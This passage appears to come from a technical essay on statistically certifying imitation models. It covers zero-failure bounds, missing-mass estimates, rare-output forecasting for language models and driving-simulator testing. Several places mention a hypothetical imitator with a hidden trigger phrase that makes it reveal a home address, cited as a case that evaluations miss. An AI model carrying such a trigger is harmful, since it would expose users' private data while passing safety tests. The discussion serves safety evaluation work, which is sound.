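A certifier who knows the trigger can get a much lower limit by separately bounding how often the trigger occurs and how often the imitator fails when it does. If 10,000 logged episodes contain no child, then at 97.5% confidence a child appears in at most 1 in 2,700 episodes. If the imitator brakes in all of a million staged encounters with children, its failure rate in such encounters is at most 3.7 in a million, also at 97.5% confidence. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1.4 failures in a billion episodes, at 95% confidence overall. This assumes that the staged encounters resemble real ones and that the imitator doesn't meet children more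 often than human drivers do, for example by taking short cuts past schools. The method also doesn't cover triggers that nobody has thought of.

### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, examined whether test driving could demonstrate that self-driving cars are reliable. It used the same calculation, with miles in place of episodes.

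American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher American death rate for 2023, 1.26 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 238 million miles.

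Google's cars had by then driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the rule above, this showed only that their death rate was below 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 210 times the human rate.

Zero deaths is the best case, and a fleet exactly as safe as people has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating its death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and the same fleet about 400 years. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety against fatal crashes before release, and that some uncertainty may remain whatever other methods developers use.

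The human rate in this comparison is precise only because the United States counts road deaths nationwide, over nearly three trillion miles of driving a year. No such statistics exist for most of the acts that worry developers of other imitation models, such as one that imitates customer-service agents, and the log is the only evidence of how often people commit them.

### Situations that are missing from the log

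Counting works for acts and triggers that someone has named. For everything else, the certifier can at least estimate how often something new will happen. This is the missing mass, the total probability of the situations that never occur in the log. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2026) gives the expected missing mass as $\sum_j w_j(1-w_j)^N$, where $w_j$ is the probability of situation $j$.

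The certifier doesn't know the $w_j$, but the Good–Turing estimate (I. J. Good, 1953) doesn't require them. It estimates the probability that the next record shows a new situation as $N_1/N$, where $N$ is the number of records in the log and $N_1$ is the number of situations that occur exactly once. Suppose we remove one record from a log of a million and look for its situation among the other 999,999. We won't find it exactly when that situation occurs once in the full log. If 40,000 situations occur exactly once, this happens for 4% of the records. We compare the next record with a log of almost the same size, so we expect its situation to be new with a probability of about 4%.

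A certificate needs a margin on top of the estimate. Mourtada quotes a bound by which the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}$ with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the distribution. We also have to allow for error in $N_1$. Replacing one record changes $N_1$ by at most 2, so by a standard inequality $N_1/N$ falls more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/N}$ below its average with probability at most $\delta$. Sharing the error probability equally between the two gives

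$$\text{missing mass}\;\le\;\frac{N_1}{N}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} .$$

For the log in the example, the limit at 95% confidence is 4.5%.

The margin shrinks so slowly that, even if no situation occurred exactly once, proving this way that the missing mass is at most one in a million would take about 20 trillion records. Mourtada proves a newer bound with a margin proportional to $1/N$, but its constants are so large that this margin is smaller than the first only beyond roughly 150 million records. Usually no margin can shrink faster than $1/N$. If some group of situations has a total probability of one in a million, a log misses the whole group with probability $(1-10^{-6})^N$, so we again need about three million records.

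The estimate also depends on what counts as the same situation. If a situation includes its entire history, every record is unique and the estimate is 100%. To get a figure like 4%, the certifier has to group situations, perhaps by road type, weather and nearby traffic. A familiar group can still contain a situation that calls for a different response from the others.

The 4% is the rate at which new situations occur, but those situations may contain a much larger share of the danger. Suppose one record in 10,000 involves danger, spread over 1,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 million records. A log of a million records has a 90% chance of missing any given kind. Situations missing from the log therefore account for about 90% of the danger but only 4% of all situations that occur, which makes danger over 200 times as common in new situations as in familiar ones.

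People avoid danger, so records of their behaviour contain few examples of it. Li and colleagues report that SHRP 2, a large study of ordinary American driving, recorded only one to two thousand crashes, most of them minor, over millions of miles.

### Many episodes from few people

All these calculations assume independent episodes. Suppose that 50 drivers supply a log of 10,000 episodes, 200 each, and that a particular dangerous act never occurs in it. The rule gives a limit of 0.03%. But if each driver either always or never commits the act, we learn as much from one episode per driver as from 200. The log then contains only 50 independent observations, and the limit is $1-0.05^{1/50}$, or 5.8%.

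That higher limit is valid however strongly a driver's episodes depend on each other, provided that the drivers are an independent sample. The certifier would like something between 0.03% and 5.8%, and for acts that do occur, survey statisticians have a standard correction. With $n$ episodes per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between episodes by the same person, a frequency estimated from the log is about as precise as one from

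$$\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 episodes to 478, and even a correlation of 0.01 reduces them to about 3,300. For an act that never occurs in the log, though, the log offers no way to measure the correlation, so any value has to come from somewhere else.

Good–Turing has the same problem, but it is easy to fix. The certifier takes out one person at a time, instead of one record, and counts the records whose situations nobody else met. If 150,000 records are in situations that only one person met, including the 40,000 situations that occur once, then about 15% of a new person's situations will be new, rather than the 4% estimated by taking out single records.

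Test runs can also depend on each other. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats every mile as an independent trial, but all the cars in a fleet may run the same software and so share the same faults. If a fault appears only in snow, driving more miles in the Arizona desert won't reveal it.

### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

A count of zero leaves out the probabilities an imitator gave to the dangerous act, which the certifier can compute. Two imitators can both have clean records even if one gave the act a probability of 1% in several situations and the other never gave it more than one in a billion. The certifier can try to extrapolate from these probabilities.

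Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for language models. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. They then asked how high this probability gets as the number of queries grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

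$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

when $n$ is large. They fitted the two constants to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time queries become ten times rarer, one query in 100,000 will have a probability of at least 1.7%, although no query in the test came close to that.

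Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the single worst query, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% were. The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside the factor-of-ten range must have been far outside it.

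They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Even 34% is too high for a 95% certificate, which can underestimate the risk at most 5% of the time. A developer could add a safety margin based on past errors, but this would help only if the next behaviour follows the same pattern.

The method assumes that the ten highest probabilities already belong to the tail and that the tail keeps its shape. It would fail on the imitator that reveals a home address when a message contains a certain phrase. If none of the 900 test queries contains the phrase, their probabilities don't reflect this behaviour, and extending the line through the top ten gives a reassuringly low forecast. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection in traffic research, where analysts use extreme-value theory to estimate crash rates from near misses.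 They argue that the assumptions about the tail are strong and hard to verify.

Jones and colleagues also forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead, and they drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail.

### Making dangerous situations more common

A tester who controls the environment can produce dangerous situations on purpose and correct for their added frequency afterwards. This is importance sampling again, but the tester changes how often situations arise and leaves the imitator unchanged. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in ordinary traffic and $G(x)$ in the test, the tester weights each result from $x$ by $P(x)/G(x)$.

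Suppose that children run into the road in one ordinary episode in 100,000 and that the imitator fails to brake for 1% of them, so that it fails in one episode in 10 million. If the tester makes a child run into the road in one episode in ten, 10,000 runs will contain about 1,000 children and ten failures. Each failure gets a weight of $1/10{,}000$ because children appear 10,000 times as often in the test as in ordinary episodes. The estimated failure rate is then $10\times0.0001/10{,}000$, or one in 10 million, which is correct.

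*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for complete traffic scenes. At critical moments, the software picks the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it take risky manoeuvres more often. All the other vehicles behave normally, so most of the ratios stay at exactly 1. This limits the problem that made the weights of long human episodes unusable. The tester also knows both sets of probabilities, at least for the simulated traffic.

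To pick the risky manoeuvres, the software uses a stand-in for the car under test, called a surrogate model, to predict when the car would crash. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, point out that if the surrogate is safe in some situations where the real car isn't, the test will rarely include them and may underestimate the crash rate. As with reweighted human logs, an estimate that is right on average is little help when a typical test contains none of the rare runs with large weights. Yang, Bai and colleagues therefore combine several surrogates and adjust the mixture as results come in, which helps as long as at least one surrogate shares the car's weakness.

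Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as the surrogate, so their test concentrates on situations where a person might crash. An imitator that differs from people may crash in other situations. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Their framework also includes a test of basic skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in. They assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and in the cut-in example they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. They also leave out cases they class as trivial, where the car needs to do little or nothing. The resulting confidence level therefore can't account for an imitator that fails in an easy case for reasons a person wouldn't anticipate.

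### Matching simulated errors to crash statistics

The ordinary traffic in such a test has to be realistic too, including other drivers' mistakes. A simulator trained on normal driving records learns little about crashes because the records contain so few. Liu and colleagues therefore add human errors by hand. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers divide errors into types, such as failing to notice something, making a bad decision and falling asleep, and take the typical share of each type from studies of crash causes.

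They then adjust the error probabilities until the simulated crashes match real statistics. If $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error type $i$ to crashes of type $k$, and $I_i$ is the factor by which they scale that error, the predicted frequency is

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i .$$

An optimiser finds the factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring these predictions closest to the recorded frequencies of rear-end collisions, sideswipes and other crash types.

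The formula assumes that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This is wrong for crashes that happen only when two people err at once, because doubling both error rates produces four times as many. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they rerun the simulation after each adjustment until the results settle.

The repetition can fix the totals, but different causes can produce the same totals. Frequent short lapses of attention and rare long ones might produce equally many rear-end collisions. An imitator that keeps a generous distance would cope with the short lapses but perhaps not the long ones, so its estimated crash rate depends on which kind the simulator contains. The statistics are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported.

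Li and colleagues criticise simulators for varying physical conditions independently, which makes dangerous combinations too rare. Suppose ice occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes, and fog and late braking in 1 in 100 each. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 10 million episodes. If half of all icy episodes are also foggy, all three coincide 50 times as often. Importance sampling can't correct this, because its weights restore the simulator's original probabilities.

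Crash statistics cover far more human driving than any log of individual episodes. But this method uses them to improve the simulated people around the imitator, and the test measures how often the imitator crashes among those people, not how closely its driving matches a person's.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

A certifier with the imitator's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a small language model ranks a particular token, a word or piece of a word, as the most likely next one. They chose tokens that the model ranks first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, and obtained the true rates by running the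 model on 4.3 billion inputs.

One approach used importance sampling over inputs and searched for inputs that produce the token. The other extrapolated from activations without finding any such input. For the second approach, Wu and Hilton split each activation into two parts that both contribute to the token's score. They then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the token.

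That step assumes the two parts are independent. If one unusual word raises both parts and occurs in one input in 10,000, the method may estimate a rate of one in 100 million when the true rate is one in 10,000. Importance sampling did better overall in the paper's tests, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But a search that finds no input with the rare output gives an estimate of zero, the result a certifier most needs to avoid.

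*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a higher one, and so on through nine thresholds, the probability of passing them all is one in a billion. At each stage, the method keeps the activations with the highest scores, copies them and varies the copies slightly.

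The varied copies have to remain realistic, so the method needs a model of what activations normally look like. Parulekar and Liu fit one to a sample, and the accuracy of the final estimate depends on how good that fit is far out in the tail, where the sample has almost no data. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, their method had smaller errors than the independence-based method in models with one and four layers, and the two nearly tied in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the independence-based method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. A certifier would usually prefer overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate in three small models doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

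Wu and Hilton's experiments were also much simpler than anything an imitator does. Their inputs were random strings of tokens with known probabilities, and the rare event was a single token. Advice that could poison someone might take thousands of forms, and nobody knows the probabilities of the messages it would be replying to.

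## Experiments that compare prediction error with what imitators do when run

A held-out score measures how well an imitator predicts actions in situations that people reached. Once deployed, the imitator reaches situations through its own actions. To find out whether the score predicts what it does there, researchers train several imitators, score each on held-out actions, and then run each in a closed loop. Such runs are easy only in simulation, and the demonstrator is often another program because a program can supply any number of demonstrations.

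### Equal loss, different conduct

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, made the imitator's task about as easy as it can be. The demonstrator was a neural network trained by trial and error to move five simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Both the demonstrator and the simulated physics were deterministic. The imitators had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and the default class of imitators included networks of the demonstrator's type, so realizability held.

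The walker's prediction error on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but its reward rose and fell sharply, even between consecutive updates. The researchers then took a checkpoint that walked well and changed its weights slightly in two directions. Across these small changes, the held-out error varied almost linearly, while the reward varied erratically. A certifier who saw only the held-out errors couldn't have told the good walkers from bad ones with nearly the same weights.

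A shortage of data wasn't the cause, because the swings persisted when every training step used fresh demonstrations. Larger networks and standard regularisation didn't stop them either. Each training update uses a small random batch of data, which makes the weights jitter, and the walker's feedback loop turns the jitter into large differences in behaviour. Larger batches and smaller updates calmed the swings but slowed training. The cheapest remedy was to keep a running average $\tilde\theta$ of the weights $\theta$,

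$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta+\gamma\,\theta ,$$

with a small $\gamma$, and to use the averaged network as the imitator. This reduced the swings in every setup that Block and colleagues tried and never hurt performance. Averaging makes it more likely that the frozen model is a good one, but it can't certify the model that a developer actually has.

The same study includes a smaller test on language models that write children's stories. Checkpoints a few updates apart continued the same story differently. In one version a boy and his dog fight over a ball, and in another they share it. This is weaker evidence of unfaithful imitation than a fall, because the models always chose their most likely next word, so a change in a word's probability from 49.9% to 50.1% can change the rest of the story. If the models sampled their words instead, such a change would barely alter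 how often each story appears.

### How a feedback loop multiplies errors

Suppose a driver keeps a car parallel to the lane and always 1 cm from its centre. At each step, imitator A moves the car away from the centre by 1% of its current offset, while imitator B moves it towards the centre by the same fraction. The offset in the recorded data is always 1 cm, so both imitators are wrong there by 0.1 mm per step and have the same squared error.

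When they drive, A's offset grows by 1% per step. It passes 2 metres after 533 steps and would reach 210 metres after 1,000. B's offset shrinks to almost nothing.

Block and colleagues prove a general version. They construct a system of this kind in which an imitator's action differs from the expert's by at most $\delta$ times the distance from a resting state. Over $H$ steps, the squared prediction error is at most of order $H\delta^2$, but the loss of reward can be at least of order

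$$H\big(e^{cH\delta}-1\big)$$

for some constant $c>0$. Their explanation of the swings is that training keeps bouncing between imitators like A and imitators like B, which the loss doesn't distinguish.

### When the higher loss goes with the better robot

The size of the multiplication also depends on the machinery between the imitator and the world. An imitator that controls a robot arm usually outputs a target position for each joint. A controller then turns the target into a turning force, much like a spring with a damper:

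$$\text{torque}=K_p\,(\text{target}-\text{position})-K_d\cdot\text{velocity}.$$

The two gains, $K_p$ and $K_d$, set the stiffness and damping. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) investigated how these gains affect imitation. Its simulations kept the recorded movements nearly identical for every combination of gains and changed only the targets that the imitator had to predict.

Imitators had higher held-out squared errors with soft, strongly damped controllers than with stiff ones, but they succeeded more often when run. The increase in success rate was statistically significant in all six tasks, with 100 runs for each combination of gains.

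We can see why from the formula. At a stiffness of 1,000 newton-metres per radian, a target that is wrong by 0.01 radians produces 10 newton-metres of unwanted torque. At a stiffness of 100, the same error produces 1 newton-metre, but squared error counts the two mistakes equally. A soft spring also has to stretch further to deliver the same torque, so its targets lie further from the arm's actual position and are harder for imitators to predict. To check this explanation, Bronars and colleagues replayed fixed action sequences with random noise about as large as typical prediction errors. Soft controllers kept their high success rate, while stiff ones failed completely.

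In a further test, people steered a real robot arm by remote control through 100 demonstrations at each of four extreme settings. The soft, strongly damped setting again produced the most successful imitator.

Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, turns the mechanism into a bound. For a single joint, let $L$ be the squared prediction error, including an allowance for how much worse it may be in a run than in the validation data. Let $\Gamma$ be the factor by which the controller and the arm multiply it. The probability that the joint strays by $r$ or more at some point during $T$ steps is then at most

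$$2(T+1)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r^2}{2\,\Gamma L}\Big).$$

In the simplest case, $\Gamma$ is proportional to $K_p/K_d$. A controller with a quarter of the stiffness and twice the damping has an eighth of the amplification, so it does better even if its squared prediction error is four times as large. For 1,000 steps and a failure probability of 1%, the tolerance $r$ must be about five times $\sqrt{\Gamma L}$.

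Seo assumes that errors average zero and are independent from step to step, and treats the arm's movements as linear near the demonstrated path. An imitator that always reaches slightly too far to the left violates the first assumption, and contact with an object can violate the other two.

The experiment compares imitators that work through different controllers, so it doesn't show that the imitator with the lower loss does worse when both use the same controller. But a loss that has proved low enough on one robot may be far too high on another.

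### Why the chain rule still holds

These experiments measure error as a distance between actions, and a small distance between two actions can correspond to a large KL. This is why their results seem to conflict with the chain rule for KL, by which errors in the situations that humans reach limit what can happen in an episode.

To see this, let the driver's sideways movement vary randomly by $\sigma=1$ mm per step, and start the car at the centre of the lane. Imitator A varies by the same amount but still adds 1% of the current offset. For two bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ and means that differ by $d$, the KL is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The human's average squared offset after $t$ steps is about $t\sigma^2$, so with $\delta=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000$ the episode KL is about

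$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\delta^2\,t\,\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}\approx\frac{(\delta T)^2}{4}=25\text{ nats}.$$

A's squared prediction error is only 5% above that of a perfect copy. Yet after 1,000 steps the human is typically 3 cm from the centre, while the same calculation puts A about 150 metres away. The squared error barely indicates this gap, whereas a KL of 25 nats is 250 times the budget of 0.1 from the first section.

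The feedback loop multiplies an early error by about $e^{\delta T}$ over the episode. Keeping the KL below 0.1 requires $\delta T$ below 0.63, which keeps the multiplication less than twofold. So a small episode KL rules out exponential growth here.

But the KL may be large, or even infinite. If the driver never varies, $\sigma$ is zero, and the KL is infinite for any imitator that doesn't reproduce every steering movement exactly, including the harmless imitator B. Even when movements are recorded to finite precision, the KL can still be large. An imitator that narrows each movement down to ten equally likely recorded values, one of them correct, has a KL of 2.3 nats per step, or 2,300 nats over 1,000 steps. Real people's movements vary, so the KL can be finite for an imitator that predicts the whole distribution of their actions, but not for one that predicts only a single best action.

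### Continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that nobody can learn a deterministic policy over continuous actions to within a small total variation or Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues' training guarantees, which don't get worse with episode length, depend on one of these distances. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore ask what error measured as distance between actions can guarantee, and their main theorem is discouraging even for well-behaved systems.

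They assume that the expert is deterministic and smooth, so that a small change in the situation changes the action only a little. The system is smooth and stable too, which means that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and without any control. The learner sees only the expert's demonstrations and must return a smooth imitator that is deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every situation. For some families of such problems, the imitator's error when run is at least

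$$e^{cH}\quad\text{for some constant } c>0$$

times the smallest error that any method could achieve on the expert's own situations. The bound applies to every learning method that uses only the demonstrations.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the system. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would be a poor imitation of either expert. Any smooth imitator that copies the demonstrations well destabilises one of the systems, and small errors then grow exponentially. A certifier that has only these demonstrations faces the same difficulty, because a fixed imitator can be stable in one system and unstable in the other.

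The theorem concerns the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid it. Ordinary imitation limits error growth if the expert's situations are varied enough. In their simulation of a hard case, the expert never moved along one of the possible directions, and an ordinary imitator's error accumulated in that direction. Imitators that sampled their actions from a flexible distribution did better, and planning four or eight actions at a time helped further. A controller that did nothing eventually did better than all of them, because the system was stable by itself. If the system isn't stable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

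### Models of human drivers

Of the experiments so far, only the test on the real arm used human demonstrations. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted most of their models to human data. They mainly asked which models make good partners for training robots, but they also report how the models behaved when run.

For driving, the researchers used highD, which contains about 110,000 vehicle paths recorded by drones over German motorways. Three models follow rules from traffic research, for example that a driver should always be able to stop if the car ahead brakes hard. The researchers fitted one to three parameters per model, such as preferred speed or reaction time, and took the rest from earlier studies. They took the lane-changing rules entirely from those studies because the recordings contain few complete lane changes. Three neural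 networks, trained on about 1.7 million examples, learned to predict a car's acceleration from a description of the car and up to seven neighbours. Two other models accelerated at random.

Each model then drove simulated cars on a three-lane motorway 420 metres long. To measure likeness, Jiang and colleagues compared how speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and speed relative to it were distributed in the simulated and the real traffic, and averaged the four KL values:

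| Model | Average KL from human data | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps rules | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß rules | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| Intelligent Driver rules | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |
| Basic network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
| Network with a mixture of actions | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Network with attention to past states | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
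| Random, wider sideways range | 0.06 | 98% | 87% |

The basic network is the closest to people by this measure, and even random acceleration is closer than any of the rule-based models. Jiang and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that the fitted models capture meaningful features of real driving, but they call the networks poor models of people because of the crash rates.

Summarising an episode by a few features never increases KL, so these values are lower limits on the KL between whole drives. None of the four features records whether the car is still on the road, and the crashes give a better limit. If people never crash on such a stretch and the basic network crashes in 63% of drives, then by the inequality for acts that humans never take, the KL between whole drives is at least 1.0 nat, over 30 times the average in the table.

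The study doesn't relate held-out loss to crash rates, because the networks had different loss functions. The networks' crash rates may also overstate how badly one imitator would do among human drivers, since the cars around it ran the same faulty model.

The rule-based models had a clean crash record but were not good copies of human drivers. Cars under the Gipps rules kept an average distance of 95 metres, compared with 48 metres for people, and their accelerations varied about 19 times as much as people's.

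The same researchers modelled how people hand an object to someone, using 1,281 recorded movements. A model that adapts recorded movement shapes without reacting to the other person was closer to people than the three networks were, with an average KL of 0.50 against 1.49 to 2.10. A network came first on some other measures of likeness, so which model looks most human depends on the measure.

### Certifying success by direct trials

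A developer can run the imitator and count its successes instead of predicting its closed-loop behaviour from its prediction error. The count already includes any effect the feedback loop has on errors. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) shows what a developer can prove from a small number of such runs about a robot that learned from human demonstrations.

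Suppose it succeeds in 18 of 20 runs. The standard lower limit on its success rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value $p$ at which 18 or more successes would have a probability of only 5%:

$$190\,p^{18}(1-p)^2+20\,p^{19}(1-p)+p^{20}=0.05 .$$

The coefficient 190 is the number of ways to place two failures among 20 runs. The solution is $p=0.717$, so the developer can claim a success rate of at least 71.7% with 95% confidence, although the observed rate is 90%.

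This limit is slightly too cautious because the number of successes is always a whole number. Vincent and colleagues revive a tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count before calculating the limit. If the random number is 0.5, the limit rises to 74.2%. No other valid lower limit underestimates the true rate by less on average. But two laboratories with the same results can report different limits, and the guarantee no longer holds if a developer redraws the random number until the result looks good.

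Robotics researchers commonly report fewer than 50 runs. Even after 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 17, by the rule for zero occurrences.

For outcomes measured on a scale, such as how far from its goal the robot stops, a similar bound covers the whole distribution at once. Its simple form adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$ to every observed frequency, which is 0.17 for 50 runs at 95% confidence. If two of the 50 runs end more than 10 cm from the goal, then at the same confidence at most 21% of future runs will do so. A binomial limit for that one threshold would be 12%, but the developer would have to choose the threshold before seeing the results.

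Unlike most certificates in earlier sections, these limits need no assumption about the policy, the robot or the physics, and they don't get worse with longer episodes or more complicated situations. They require independent runs under the same conditions. Vincent and colleagues warn against continuing to test until enough runs have gone well, and against letting the light change as the sun sets. They recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing. A developer who repeats the test five times and reports only the best result has up to a 23% chance of overstating the policy's performance, instead of 5%.

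Trials in a simulator prove success only in the simulator, even if the simulator's crash rates match real statistics. Bronars and colleagues found a mismatch when they moved robot policies from simulation to a real arm. The simulator reproduced the arm's recorded movements most accurately for stiff, strongly damped controllers. But with those controllers, the real arm departed furthest from the simulated one once a policy was in control, often because the real arm began to oscillate.

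Direct trials also measure success rather than likeness to people. A robot can complete a task every time in a way that no person would, and an imitator that copies people's failures may score worse than one that doesn't. To test likeness, the developer has to compare the imitator's runs with human episodes that start from the same conditions. The earlier calculation for a fixed list of tests still applies, but both frequencies are now estimated from samples, so the developer needs a little over four times as many human episodes, and an equal number of runs. For 1,000 events such as "the car changed lanes twice", a precision of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the comparison takes about 9,000 of each. It covers how the imitator behaves in the situations its own actions lead to, but it can miss a catastrophe that happens in one run out of 100, because that frequency is well within the margin of error.
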